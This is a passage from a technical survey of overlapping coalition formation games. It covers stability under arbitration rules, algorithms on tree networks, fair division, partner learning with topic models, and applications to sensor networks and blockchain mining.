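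Zick and colleagues also observe, in a game of their own, that the more lenient the reaction, the more evenly an agent's payoff has to be spread across its projects. Agent 2 shares two identical projects with agent 3 and receives 0 from one and 2 from the other. It could earn 1 alone with the time that either project takes. Under the refined rule, it would leave the project that gives it 0. Under the sensitive rule, it would then lose the 2 from the other project, so it stays.

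They also describe another division in this game as stable under the conservative rule but not the sensitive one, although it is unstable under both. Agents 2 and 3 receive 40 between them, but on their own they could keep their two projects, together worth 40, and agent 2 could earn another 2 in its remaining time.

### Checking stability on trees and similar networks

Applying the test requires finding each group's best deviation, which Zick and colleagues show can be hard even with two agents if the arbitration function is complicated enough. In their proof, the agents share many small projects, which pay agent 1 nothing, and one large project, which pays it well. Each small project represents a set of elements, and agent 1 keeps its pay from the large project only if the small projects it stays in together cover every element. To free as many units as possible, agent 1 must find the smallest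 cover, which is an NP-hard problem.

No real partner would react like this, but the proof shows that a rule can itself cause difficulty. Zick and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the rule to be local, so that a coalition's payment depends only on what the deviators do to that coalition. The conservative, refined and optimistic rules are local, but the sensitive rule is not, because C's payment to agent 3 depends on what happened in A.

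If the rule is local, coalitions have at most two members and the interaction graph is a tree, an algorithm can check whether an outcome is stable. Its running time is polynomial in the number of agents and the largest number of units any agent has. The algorithm resembles the one for finding the best plan on a tree. For each group, it computes the excess, which is the most the group could get by deviating minus what the group receives now. The outcome is stable if no group has a positive excess.

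The algorithm works from the leaves of the tree up to the root. For each agent, and each number of units the agent might use in its part of the tree, it finds the largest excess of any group in which that agent is the member closest to the root. For each agent directly below, it compares bringing that agent into the deviating group with leaving it outside and collecting whatever the arbitration function allows. Only connected groups need checking, because any disconnected group with a positive excess contains a connected group that also has a positive excess.

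For networks with loops, the time grows with the treewidth in the same way as for finding the best plan.

### Finding a stable outcome

The checking algorithm can also help find stable payments for a given coalition structure. As in threshold task games, the payments come from solving a linear program, and here the checking algorithm finds any condition that a proposed division violates. On trees, this takes polynomial time for the conservative, refined and optimistic rules.

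Zick, Chalkiadakis and Elkind (2012), in *Overlapping Coalition Formation Games*, prove that under the conservative rule on a tree, the agents can start with any structure that has the highest total earnings, and show how to divide those earnings. Each agent keeps everything it earns alone. From its work with the agent above it in the tree, it takes only what its own branch could have earned with the units it put into that work, and the agent above takes the rest.

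Every branch then receives the maximum it could earn by itself. If some group could do better by leaving, the branch containing it could earn more than this maximum, which is impossible.

The division depends heavily on which agent is the root. In the earlier threshold task game, three agents have 2 units each, and agent 2 splits its units between two teams that each earn 1. Suppose agents 1 and 3 cannot work together. If agent 2 is the root, it receives the total payoff of 2. If agent 1 is the root, agents 1 and 2 receive 1 each. Agent 3 receives nothing in either case, although it does the same work in both.

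The guarantee does not extend to the refined rule. In an earlier example, agents 1 and 2 could do two joint projects worth 10 each, and agent 2 could also work with agent 3. The refined core was empty even though that interaction graph is a chain, the simplest kind of tree. The guarantee also does not extend to networks with loops. If three agents have one unit each and every pair can earn 1, even the conservative core is empty.

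### Linear bottleneck games

Linear bottleneck games always have a stable outcome, for any network and even under the optimistic rule. A task's value in these games is proportional to the smallest contribution, so anything another agent contributes beyond that amount adds no value.

Zick and colleagues give network flow as one application. Suppose a network has two links in a row, L and M, each with its own owner. L can carry 7 gigabytes and M can carry 5. Sender P has 4 gigabytes that need to cross only L and are worth 3 per gigabyte on delivery. Sender Q has 6 gigabytes that need to cross both links and are worth 5 per gigabyte on delivery. One task involves P and L, and the other involves Q, L and M, so L can be in two coalitions at once.

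The best plan is to send 5 gigabytes for Q, which fills M, and use L's remaining capacity to send 2 for P. The total is 25 + 6 = 31.

The linear program for this plan maximises the sum of *π*ⱼ*c*ⱼ, where *c*ⱼ is the amount of task *j* and *π*ⱼ is its value per unit, without exceeding any agent's stock *W*ᵢ.

Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Solving the dual here gives the prices described earlier. It minimises the sum of *W*ᵢ*γ*ᵢ, where *γ*ᵢ is agent *i*'s price per unit, subject to the constraint that the prices of the agents needed for each task *j* add up to at least *π*ⱼ. Each agent then receives its price for every unit it contributes.

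| Agent | Gigabytes available | Gigabytes used | Price per gigabyte | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender P | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender Q | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Link L | 7 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Link M | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The prices reflect how scarce each resource is. With one more gigabyte of capacity on L, P could send another gigabyte worth 3. With one more on M, Q could send a gigabyte worth 5 in place of one from P worth 3 on L, for a gain of 2. More data from P or Q would add nothing, because both already have more than they can send.

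The payments work because optimal solutions have two properties, together known as complementary slackness. First, an agent with unused resources has a price of zero. Second, for each task the agents perform, the prices add up to exactly what the task earns, so the payments distribute all of it. For Q's task, 0 + 3 + 2 = 5.

The proof of stability compares what deviators gain and lose:

- **New work:** No task pays more per unit than the combined prices of the agents it needs. The deviators' new earnings therefore cannot exceed the value, at these prices, of the resources they free.
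- **Projects they leave:** The resources they take out are worth exactly what those projects were paying them.
- **Projects they reduce:** Under the optimistic rule, the remaining partners still receive their full old pay, so the deviators bear the whole loss. This loss equals the prices of all the partners' lost contributions, including those of partners who stay, so it is at least as large as the value of what the deviators withdrew.

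The deviators' losses are therefore at least as large as their gains. For example, if L moves one gigabyte of capacity from Q's task to P's, the owners of L and P together earn 3 more from P's task. But Q's task earns 5 less, and L's owner has to cover that loss, so the two owners are worse off by a total of 2.

Solving the linear program gives both the plan and the prices. But in a network where data can take many routes, each route is a separate task, and the number of routes can grow exponentially. Zick and colleagues note that flow problems have more compact formulations.

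In their paper on arbitration, Zick and colleagues show that the refined core is also never empty in a wider class of games if returns are proportional, meaning that doubling all resources exactly doubles the most that agents can earn with them. They state the result for increasing returns too, but it fails there. Suppose three agents have one hour each and every pair earns the square of its smaller contribution. Doubling the hours quadruples the earnings. The three agents can earn at most 1 in total, by having one pair work together full-time, but any pair could earn 1 by itself, so even the conservative core is empty.

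### A stable division may not be a fair one

In the network example, the senders own all the data and receive nothing, but other divisions would also be stable. If Q took 5 of the 10 that M receives, no group could gain by leaving, because M has no other customer. The dual prices give one stable division among many, and they favour whoever owns the scarce resource.

The Shapley value, the best-known approach to fair division, pays each agent the amount by which its joining raises the group's earnings, averaged over all possible joining orders. Zick and Elkind extend it to overlapping coalitions in two ways. One version uses what each group could earn with its best plan. The other takes the current coalitions as fixed and uses what each coalition would lose without a given member's contribution.

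The paper compares the versions using three agents with 5, 2 and 1 units. A task that needs 4 units pays 6, and a task that needs 8 units pays 12. Agent 1 can earn 6 by itself, but the group needs all 8 units to earn 12. The version based on best plans gives the agents 8, 2 and 2. If the agents do the smaller task twice and each splits its units equally between the two copies, neither copy can succeed without all three agents. The version based on current coalitions therefore gives them 4 each.

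Agent 1 would leave under equal pay because it can earn 6 alone, although equal pay seems fair if one looks only at the two projects. The division of 8, 2 and 2 is in the conservative core. In other games, no division is both fair and stable, because the core may be empty even though the Shapley value always exists.

Zick and Elkind left open whether the version based on best plans is always stable in games that meet the 2010 definition of convexity. Results from the 2014 paper imply that it is always stable under the conservative rule. As explained earlier, these games correspond to ordinary convex games, whose Shapley value is always in the core.

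The nucleolus, another standard solution, consists of the outcomes that minimize the largest excess, then the next largest, and so on. Without overlap, it contains a single division. Zick and Elkind show that with overlap it may not narrow the choice at all. If two agents need each other for a task worth 20, the conservative rule leads to an equal split. Under the refined rule, an agent's best deviation is to change nothing and keep its current share. Its excess is therefore zero whether it receives 1 or 19, so the nucleolus includes both divisions.

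Other researchers start from groups that already exist, such as the departments of a company. Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to such groups in 1977, but each agent could belong to only one. In 2006, Albizuri, Aurrecoechea and Zarzuelo proposed the configuration value, which allows the groups to overlap.

Riday and colleagues address the related question of how to divide one agent's standing among the groups it belongs to. For each pair of agents, they take what the two earn together and subtract what each earns alone. An agent's score in a group is the sum of these differences over the group's other members. The score is negative if the agent mostly duplicates the others' work.

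Suppose a legislator scores 2 on one committee and −1 on another. Riday and colleagues make each committee's share proportional to *e*^(*βc*), where *c* is the score and *β* is a positive constant. The shares are about 95 and 5 per cent with *β* = 1, and about 57 and 43 per cent with *β* = 0.1. Dividing each score by the total of the two would give shares of 200 and −100 per cent.

Riday and colleagues prove that this is the only formula that meets their requirements, provided the groups have enough members who don't share several groups. But the requirements do not determine the size of *β*, so someone still has to choose how strongly the scores count. The scores also omit any value that appears only when three or more agents work together. Riday and colleagues present the formula as separate from dividing earnings, so the agents in the earlier examples could not use it to work out how much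 to pay each other.

### Can agents know how their partners will react?

All these stability results assume a given arbitration function. But partners choose how to react, and the theory does not address whether they would want to react as the function specifies.

In outcome B of the two-company example, company 2 could move its 4 units from the campus to a small job. Under the refined rule, company 1 would then carry on with the hospital project, which pays it 8. But company 1 could earn 10 by ending that project and doing a small job with its own 4 units, so it would end the project, and company 2 would gain nothing by moving. The refined core therefore excludes outcome B because of a reaction that would be against company 1's interest.

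Even this calculation leaves out what could happen after the companies split up. They can earn at most 25 separately, compared with 30 together, so they would have good reason to negotiate again. Zick and colleagues leave the study of how coalitions form and change over time to future work.

An agent may be uncertain how its partners will react if it withdraws, but contracts often settle the consequences in advance. A mobile phone contract, for example, may charge a customer for leaving early, which is harsher than the conservative rule. Such a contract is an arbitration function that the agents have chosen themselves.

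A suitable penalty can stabilise a game that otherwise has no stable outcome. In an earlier example, agent 1 had 9 units and agents 2 and 3 had 1 each, with a large task worth 100 and a small one worth 1. The conservative core was empty because agent 1 could always drop one partner for the other. Suppose that all three agents put their spare unit into the small task and take ⅓ each, and that any group that leaves pays a fine of ⅓. Agents 1 and 2 now receive 100⅔ together. If they left, they would earn 101 and pay the fine, leaving them with the same amount. The other groups cannot gain either, and no smaller fine would be enough.

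Zick and colleagues suggest looking for the most generous arbitration function that still keeps a given game stable, but they give no general method for finding it. A contract also works only if the partners can detect a withdrawal and someone can collect the fine. An agent that puts in less effort while appearing to contribute as before may avoid the penalty.

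## Agents that must learn who works well together

The stability results so far assume that every agent knows what each possible coalition would earn. Agents that have never worked together usually know only how their past teams performed, and they have to decide from that whom to join next.

*Overlapping Coalition Formation via Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (Mamakos and Chalkiadakis, 2018) studies agents that form their own overlapping coalitions while learning which others make good partners.

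### Hidden rules for what a coalition earns

In their model, each coalition's earnings depend on a list of rules that the agents cannot see. Each rule consists of a group of agents and a value, which may be negative, and applies to every coalition that contains the whole group. It adds the value multiplied by the average fraction of their resources that the group's members put into that coalition.

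In an example from the paper, agents 1, 2 and 3 own 10, 8 and 6 units, and there are three rules:

| Group | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | −50 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 50 |

Suppose agent 1 puts 5 of its 10 units into a coalition with agent 2, which puts in all 8 of its own. The rule for agent 1 adds 0.5 × 100 = 50. The two agents contribute 75 per cent of their resources on average, so the rule for the pair subtracts 37.5. The coalition earns 12.5.

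These rules have no thresholds, but overlap can still raise the total if an agent's partners clash. Suppose agent 1 has a value of 100 with agent 2 and 100 with agent 3, but agents 2 and 3 have a value of −100 together. If all three put all their resources into one coalition, they earn 100, the same as agent 1 could earn with just one partner. If agent 1 instead splits its resources equally between two coalitions, one with each partner, and the partners contribute all of theirs, each pair earns 75, for a total of 150.

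Each agent sees what every member contributed to the coalitions it joined and what those coalitions earned. In the first example, agents 1 and 2 know that they earned 12.5, but not that agent 1 would have earned 50 by using the same 5 units alone.

### Coalitions as documents

To learn from these results, the agents use latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic modelling method that finds themes in large collections of text. It treats each document as a mixture of topics. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, that add up to 1. In news articles, for example, "goal", "match" and "striker" often appear together, so one topic would give all three a high probability. The algorithm infers the topics from the documents alone.

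Each agent's vocabulary has one word for every agent, plus "gain" and "loss". After working in a coalition, an agent writes a document in which each member's word appears once for every unit that member contributed, and "gain" or "loss" appears once for every unit of value the coalition earned or lost. If agent 1 contributes 3 units, agent 2 contributes 1 and the coalition loses 3 units of value, the document is "agent1 agent1 agent1 agent2 loss loss loss". The order of the words does not matter. If earnings vary widely, the agent may need to scale down how many times it writes "gain" or "loss".

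Each agent trains its own model on the coalitions it has joined and updates it after every round. With ten agents, agent 1 might find a topic like this:

| Word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.15 |
| Agent 4 | 0.20 |
| Agent 7 | 0.15 |
| Each of the other seven agents | 0.01 |
| Gain | 0.40 |
| Loss | 0.03 |

This topic means that coalitions in which agents 1, 4 and 7 contributed a lot have tended to be profitable. Larger gains add more copies of "gain", so the probability of that word reflects both the size and the frequency of the gains. The agent still doesn't know which rules produced the gains. Agents 4 and 7 might each work well with agent 1, or only with each other.

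### Choosing partners

In each round, one randomly chosen agent proposes coalitions, stating how many units it will contribute to each and how many it wants from each partner. A coalition forms only if everyone invited accepts, and its members share the earnings in proportion to the units they contributed. At the end of the round, all coalitions dissolve and the agents get their units back, so they don't have to plan ahead.

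The proposer ignores topics in which "gain" and "loss" have similar probabilities. For each clearly profitable topic, it proposes one coalition and invites the agents whose probabilities are more than one standard deviation above the average for all agents. In the table, this cut-off is about 0.13, so agent 1 would invite agents 4 and 7. It asks each of them to contribute in proportion to its probability. If agent 1 offers 15 units, it asks agent 4 for 20 and agent 7 for 15.

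The cut-off makes large teams hard to find. If half the agents had the same high probability and the other half had a probability near zero, no agent would exceed the cut-off, and the proposer would have no one to invite.

The proposer also puts some of its units into random coalitions, which require just one unit from each member, so it can discover partners it would otherwise never try. It uses all its units this way at the start of the game and almost none at the end.

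An agent first checks each proposal it receives against its loss-making topics. By the end of the game, it rejects a proposal if at least half of the proposed members are prominent in one of these topics. Early on, when its topics are less reliable, it is more tolerant. It then compares the remaining proposals with its profitable topics and solves a knapsack problem to choose among those that match. Each proposal's size is the number of units it asks for, and its value is the agent's share of the contributions multiplied by the difference between the probabilities of "gain" and "loss". If the agent has units left, it may also accept proposals about which its topics give no useful information.

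### What the simulations found

Mamakos and Chalkiadakis simulated 50 agents over 1,000 rounds, with about 500 units per agent and 500 hidden rules. In 5 per cent of cases, they multiplied a coalition's earnings by a random factor, which could turn a gain into a much larger loss.

They compared the topic method with two others they designed themselves. Agents using the greedy method remember their most profitable coalitions and propose similar ones again. Agents using the other method, a form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning, keep a running score for each partner and each coalition size. The table gives averages over 75 runs for the best version of each method.

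| Method | Total earned in a game | Coalitions per agent in each round | Seconds per agent in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic model with 15 topics | 119,470 | 25.17 | 0.543 |
| Greedy, remembering 15 coalitions | 51,720 | 37.64 | 0.366 |
| Q-learning | 14,530 | 38.15 | 0.009 |

The agents with topic models earned 2.3 times as much as the greedy ones by being more selective, joining a third fewer coalitions. With 250 agents and 20,000 rules, they earned even more per unit invested, over 0.1 compared with under 0.03 for the other methods.

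Mamakos and Chalkiadakis attribute the greedy method's poor results to the random factor. This is plausible, because one lucky result can keep a bad coalition on an agent's list for a long time. However, they report no runs without the random factor. They also don't compare any method with the best possible plan, so it is unclear how much more agents could earn than they do with the topic method.

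They argue that the agents' choices eventually settle because the topic algorithm is guaranteed to converge. That guarantee assumes a steady source of documents, but here the agents' choices change which documents they see. Even if the topics do settle, the resulting coalitions may not be the best.

### Choosing teams without payments

The topic method helps agents earn more, but Mamakos and Chalkiadakis leave the stability of the resulting coalitions to future work. Other researchers had earlier proposed a mechanism for self-interested agents to form stable, overlapping coalitions.

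Cohen combines learning with Nash stability, which means that no agent can gain by changing its own memberships while the others keep theirs. Cohen's example is a consulting firm whose managers assign staff to projects in areas such as finance and logistics. Two consultants might work well together in logistics but clash in finance. The managers don't know who gets on with whom, and trial projects would be expensive, so they must rely on records of past projects.

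The game has *n* agents and *k* possible teams. Each agent chooses one set of teams from its list of permitted sets, such as "finance only" or "finance and logistics". For every team *t* and every pair of agents *i* and *j*, a number *d*ᵢⱼ(*t*) between −1 and 1 measures how much each benefits, on average, from working with the other in that team, and it is the same for both. An agent's utility is the sum of these numbers over all its teams and its teammates in each. Agents cannot pay one another.

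### Why the agents stop moving

Suppose three consultants can each join finance, logistics or both, and their pair values are as follows:

| Pair | Value in finance | Value in logistics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

They all start in finance, and each then changes teams if it can gain by doing so.

| Step | Finance | Logistics | Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Half the sum |
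|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | – | −0.2, 0.8, −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 moves to logistics | 1, 2 | 3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 joins logistics as well | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1.1, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.1 |

After these two moves, no consultant can gain by changing teams, so the arrangement is Nash stable.

At each step, half the sum of the agents' utilities rises by exactly as much as the agent that moves gains. When agent 3 leaves finance, it gains 0.6. Agent 1 gains 0.8 because it no longer has to work with agent 3, and agent 2 loses 0.2. Together, agents 1 and 2 gain 0.6, the same as agent 3, so the sum rises by 1.2 and half the sum rises by 0.6.

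This holds in general because a move changes only the pair values that involve the mover. Each of these values appears twice in the sum of utilities, once for each partner, so half the sum changes by exactly the mover's gain. Every improving move therefore raises this half-sum, and the agents can never return to an earlier arrangement. Since there are finitely many arrangements, they must eventually reach one that no agent wants to leave. Game theorists call a quantity like this half-sum a potential function.

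A stable arrangement is not always the best one. If agent 1 moves first in the example, it goes to logistics alone, and agent 3 then joins logistics while staying in finance. This is also stable, but the utilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, and the half-sum is only 0.7. Agents 1 and 2 would do better if agent 3 left finance, but they cannot make it leave. If payments were possible, they could compensate agent 3 for the 0.2 it would lose, since they would gain 1 between them.

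The argument also holds only if each pair's value is the same for both partners. If agent 1 wants to be in agent 2's team and agent 2 wants to avoid agent 1, agent 1 can follow agent 2 from team to team forever.

The potential argument also requires pair values to stay fixed when other agents join or leave the team. Cohen's main experiments and one of the proofs let these values depend on team size. Suppose two agents each get 1 from working together, but every pair in a team of three gets only 0.2. An agent that was working alone gains 0.4 by joining them, while the half-sum falls from 1 to 0.6. In such games, the argument no longer guarantees a stable arrangement. By John Nash's 1950 theorem, one still exists if agents can choose their teams at random with fixed probabilities, which Cohen also allows.

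### Overlap without a divisible resource

In the example, agent 1 worked just as well in finance after it joined logistics. Cohen's agents have no resources to divide, unlike those in an overlapping coalition formation game, so an agent in five teams is as useful to each as it would be if it belonged to only one.

An agent that may join any set of teams can consider each team almost separately and join every one whose members it likes on balance. But a real consultant has limited working hours. The lists of permitted sets can reflect this limit roughly, for instance by allowing at most two teams, but they cannot represent an agent that spends most of its time on one project and a little on another.

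### Why a stable arrangement can be hard to find

The agents always stop moving eventually, but they may take a very long time. Fifty agents that can each join either or both of two teams have about 7 × 10²³ possible arrangements, and each move may raise the half-sum by only a tiny amount.

Cohen notes that finding a stable arrangement is PLS-complete, even if each agent can join only one team. PLS is a class of problems where the goal is to find a solution that no small change can improve, and where a computer can quickly check whether such a change exists. PLS-complete problems are the hardest in this class and have no known fast algorithm.

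An approximate answer is much easier to find if the pair values are known. With 50 agents and two teams, the half-sum can vary by at most 4,900. If agents move only when they can gain at least 0.1, they stop after at most 49,000 moves.

### What the record of past teams must contain

Cohen's managers don't know the pair values, so an algorithm has to estimate them from a fixed record of past arrangements. In the easier case, the record includes a score for every pair in every team. The algorithm averages each pair's scores in each team and calculates a margin of error, which shrinks as the pair works together more often. With 10 agents, 5 teams and 99 per cent confidence, the margin is about 0.45 after 100 joint projects and 0.045 after 10,000.

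The algorithm then looks for an arrangement in which no agent could gain much by moving, even if its current teams are as bad and the alternatives as good as the margins allow.

For this to work, the record only has to cover what could happen if one agent deviated from a stable arrangement, not every possible arrangement. Cohen's condition is that, for at least one stable arrangement, the record must cover every size that each team could have after a single move. For example, if one consultant's move could create a finance team of four, the record must include a finance team of that size.

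Cohen proves that learning can fail if the record contains no teams of a certain size. In the proof, six agents choose between two teams, and the first team always has two, four or five members in the record. When it has five, each member gets 1 from every teammate. The sixth agent could gain or lose 5 by joining them, depending on how well a team of six works, and a learner cannot tell which from any number of these records. This proof relies on pair values that change with team size. If pair values are fixed, as the potential argument requires, what matters is which pairs have worked together rather than how large their teams were.

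Cohen also presents the size condition as sufficient, but it isn't. Suppose consultant 2 works only in finance, and consultant 1 must choose between finance and logistics. In every past project, consultant 1 chose logistics, while consultants 3 and 4 moved between the two. The record can then include finance and logistics teams of one, two and three people, which covers all the necessary sizes if a stable arrangement has two people in each team. But consultants 1 and 2 have never worked together, so the record is the same whether their pair value in finance is 1 or −1. Consultant 1 should choose finance in the first case and logistics in the second.

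Cohen's proof does not cover pairs that have never worked together. A large record of randomly formed teams avoids this problem because it will include every possible pair and every team size.

Even with good coverage, the mathematical guarantee requires an enormous number of past arrangements. An agent's possible gain from moving shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving the gain takes four times as many arrangements. With 10 agents and 5 teams, Cohen's formula requires more than 1.5 trillion to guarantee with 99 per cent confidence that no agent can gain more than 1 by moving. The algorithm may need far fewer in practice, but the formula gives no useful assurance to a firm with a few thousand past projects.

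### When the record contains only totals

Learning is harder if the record contains only each agent's total satisfaction. Suppose two consultants always work together on a finance project and a logistics project, have no other teammates, and each report a total of 0.4. Each might get 0.9 from finance and −0.5 from logistics, or the reverse, so their managers cannot tell which project the consultants should stop sharing.

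The managers would need some records in which the two shared only one project. If the reported total was 0.9 when the two worked together only in finance, logistics must account for the other −0.5. Cohen's algorithm makes such inferences with regression, which finds the pair values that best fit all the reported totals.

A record that covers the right team sizes is not enough to make this possible. Cohen constructs three-agent games where the record covers all the necessary sizes, but no algorithm can guarantee an arrangement in which every agent's possible gain is below 1/20.

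Cohen therefore uses a stricter condition. For each possible move away from a stable arrangement, the record must be at least as informative about the result as a certain number of direct observations of it would be. That number is a fixed fraction of the number of arrangements in the record. If the fraction is 1/100, for example, a record of 10,000 arrangements must be at least as informative about each result as 100 direct observations. The information can come from other arrangements, as in the subtraction above.

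The fraction may be very small. For games where agents can join any set of teams, Cohen shows that a fraction of 1/(2*nk*⁴) can be achieved with a large enough record, where *n* is the number of agents and *k* is the number of teams. With 10 agents and 5 teams, this is 1/12,500.

### Tests with artificial preferences

Cohen tested the algorithm on randomly generated preferences, with 5 to 25 agents, 5 to 25 possible teams and records of 100 to 30,000 arrangements. In the main tests, the record contained a score for every pair.

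The algorithm's estimate of the largest possible gain from moving became low when all the agents in the record had chosen their teams at random. The estimate fell quickly as small records grew, then more slowly, and larger groups needed more data. It did not become low when only one agent had varied its choices while the others repeated theirs.

This supports the idea that a varied record matters, but the test is somewhat circular because the estimate is an upper limit that includes the margins of error. With 10 agents and 5 teams, the margin for a pair that has never worked together is about 4.5, although every pair value lies between −1 and 1. A narrow record can therefore produce a bad score even if the algorithm happens to find a stable arrangement. Cohen generated the preferences, so it would have been better to calculate how much the agents could actually gain by moving.

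### Agents that arrive one at a time

Agents may also have to choose partners before they know who else will be available. *Coalitions on the Fly in Cooperative Games* (Zhang, Saha and colleagues, 2025) studies players who arrive one at a time and either join an existing coalition or start a new one. Each player takes the option with the highest payoff when it arrives and cannot change its choice later. An organiser tries to guide the players towards valuable coalitions by deciding in advance how each coalition will share its earnings. The coalitions are disjoint, so the results do not directly cover agents that divide their time between coalitions.

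Short-sighted choices can greatly reduce the total that players earn. Suppose any player earns 1 alone, players 1 and 2 earn 1 together, and player 3 earns 2 together with either of them. All three together would earn 10. Player 2 adds nothing to player 1's coalition, so it starts its own. Whatever player 3 then does, the total is 3. If the organiser cannot take back money it has already promised, no sharing rule can prevent this. In general, if every coalition earns between *m* and *M*, where *M* is at least 3*m*, no such rule can guarantee more than 3*m*/*M* of the best total.

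The simplest rule pays each newcomer the amount by which it raises the coalition's earnings, but this can encourage players to join the wrong team. Suppose four players each earn 1 alone. The pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} each earn 2.1, the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4} each earn 10, and the other two pairs each earn 2. No larger team earns more than 10. Player 2 joins player 1 because it receives 1.1 instead of 1. Player 3 then joins them and brings their total to 10, leaving player 4 to work alone for 1. The four players earn 11 in total, but they would earn 20 if they formed the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

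Zhang and colleagues fix this by giving part of each newcomer's contribution to the player who joined just before it. In this example, that player receives the first 2 units of value that the newcomer adds. Player 2 would now get nothing by joining player 1, so it starts its own coalition. Player 3 joins player 1 and player 4 joins player 2, and they earn the full 20.

With a suitable threshold, this rule guarantees the smaller of half the best total and 3*m*/*M* of it. When *M* is at least six times *m*, this is the best guarantee for rules that never take money back. Letting the organiser redistribute earlier payments does not raise the 3*m*/*M* limit if every player must still receive at least what it could earn alone.

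## Overlapping coalitions in sensor, wireless and edge-computing networks

Formulas for signal strength and data rates predict what a group of devices in a communication network can achieve, so the devices seldom need to find their best partners by trial and error. Their resources, such as radio channels, upload capacity and battery energy, are also easy to divide. Engineers have therefore become the main users of overlapping coalition games, although almost all their evidence comes from simulations.

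### Sensors that watch several targets

Dang, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Overlapping Coalition Formation for Efficient Data Fusion in Multi-Sensor Networks*, studied sensors that watch a wide area for intruders. Each sensor can sleep or point in one of four directions, where it sees every target within range. All the sensors that see the same target form a coalition, so a sensor with two targets in view belongs to two coalitions. Observing the second target uses no extra resources, so the sensor's only limit is that it can't point in two directions at once.

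A coalition's value is the amount of information its members gather about the target's position. If the sensors' errors are independent, two sensors provide the sum of what each provides alone. But sensors often share assumptions, such as a model of how the target moves, so their errors are correlated and they provide less than the sum. The coalition model therefore has two rules. Adding a sensor never lowers a coalition's value, and combining two groups that watch the same target gives at most the sum of their separate values. Threshold tasks break the second rule, because two agents may have no value separately and a high value together.

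The network's total value is the sum of the coalitions' values minus the running costs of the sensors that are awake. Each sensor's cost is counted once, however many coalitions it belongs to.

The first of Dang and colleagues' two algorithms is greedy, like Shehory and Kraus's, but it fixes one sensor at a time instead of one coalition. Suppose sensor 1 can point at target A, for a value of 10, or at target B, for a value of 9. Sensor 2 can point only at A, where it provides 8 alone and 12 together with sensor 1. Each sensor costs 1 to run. The algorithm points sensor 1 at A and then adds sensor 2, for a total of 10 after costs. If sensor 1 had pointed at B instead, the total would have been 15.

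With *n* sensors, the greedy algorithm's total is always at least 1/*n* of the best possible total. Sensors are never worth more together than separately, so the best possible total is at most *n* times what the best single sensor could achieve alone. The algorithm starts with that sensor, and later sensors can't lower the total because they can always sleep. This guarantee is weak, since with 20 sensors it is only 5 per cent of the best possible total.

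The second algorithm finds the best plan by branch and bound. It calculates the upper bound for an unfinished plan by adding the value each undecided sensor could produce alone.

Dang and colleagues tested both algorithms on problems with 4 to 20 sensors and the same number of targets, using 200 random problems of each size. The exact algorithm's total was on average less than 1 per cent higher than the greedy algorithm's. With 20 sensors, each with five settings, the exact algorithm typically searched about one hundred-millionth of the possible plans, which is still roughly a million.

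The greedy result is encouraging, but Dang and colleagues drew the coalition values at random, subject to the two rules, instead of calculating them from a model of sensing. They left tests on real sensor data to future work.

### Miners that join several groups

*An Overlapping Coalition Game Approach for Collaborative Block Mining* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies overlapping coalitions to phones and laptops that mine for a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that grows one block at a time. To add a block, a miner must find, by trial and error, a number that passes a mathematical test. A successful miner earns a fixed reward plus the block's transaction fees.

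Phones are too slow for mining, so the miners buy computing power from a provider with servers at nearby base stations, an arrangement called edge computing. The provider first sets a price per attempt. The miners then form coalitions, and each coalition decides how many attempts to buy. Its members pool the transactions they have collected, fill their block with those with the highest fees, and split the profit equally.

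The model limits overlap by capping the number of coalitions a miner can join, at one, two or three in the tests. Joining another coalition doesn't use up a miner's resources, because the miner can give the same list of transactions to every coalition it belongs to, and each coalition buys its own computing power.

Let *θ* be the reward a coalition could expect if it owned all the computing power. Its actual expected reward is *θ* times its share of the computing power that all the coalitions buy. Each coalition buys the amount that maximises its own profit, given what the others buy. Ye and colleagues solve for the resulting equilibrium. Leaving aside rounding and capacity limits, coalition *m* ends up with the share

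*s*ₘ = 1 − (*M* − 1) / (*θ*ₘ × Σ 1/*θ*ⱼ),

where *M* is the number of coalitions and the sum runs over all of them. Its profit is then *θ*ₘ*s*ₘ².

For example, suppose there are three miners, and *θ* is 100 for a miner working alone and 150 for a pair, because two miners know of more high-fee transactions than one does.

| Coalitions | Spent on computing | Expected rewards | Profits of miners 1, 2 and 3 |
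|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2} and {3} | 22.2 each | 33.3 each | 11.1, 11.1 and 11.1 |
| {1, 2} and {3} | 36 and 24 | 90 and 40 | 27, 27 and 16 |
| {1, 2} and {2, 3} | 37.5 each | 75 each | 18.75, 37.5 and 18.75 |

When miners 1 and 2 team up, miner 3 also gains, because fewer coalitions are competing. If miner 2 then also teams up with miner 3, both coalitions have good transactions to offer, and the total expected reward rises from 130 to 150. Miners 2 and 3 both gain. But miner 1, still partnered with miner 2, now faces a stronger competitor, and its profit falls from 27 to 18.75.

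### Why the miners may never stop moving

A miner can change its memberships in five ways. It can join another coalition, switch from one coalition to another, start a solo coalition while keeping its existing memberships, leave a coalition to work alone, or just leave. No move may lower the miner's own profit. If it joins or switches, every member of the coalition it enters must also agree, which they do only if their own profits do not fall. The members of its other coalitions have no veto, so miner 1 cannot prevent miner 2's second partnership.

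Ye and colleagues argue that the moves must eventually stop because each one produces a coalition structure that has not appeared before, and the number of structures is finite. Their proof assumes that every new structure contains the previous one, which is false when a miner leaves a coalition.

In the three-miner example, the moves could go on forever even if each miner can join only one coalition. If miners 1 and 2 start together and miner 3 starts alone, miner 1 can switch to miner 3 because it would still earn 27, and miner 3 agrees because its profit rises from 16 to 27. Miner 2 is now alone with a profit of 16, so it would accept miner 1 back, and miner 1 can keep switching between the two without breaking a rule.

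Requiring every move to strictly raise the mover's profit would end this loop, but the proof would also need some quantity that rises with every move, because a move can still hurt other miners.

### How much the miners gain

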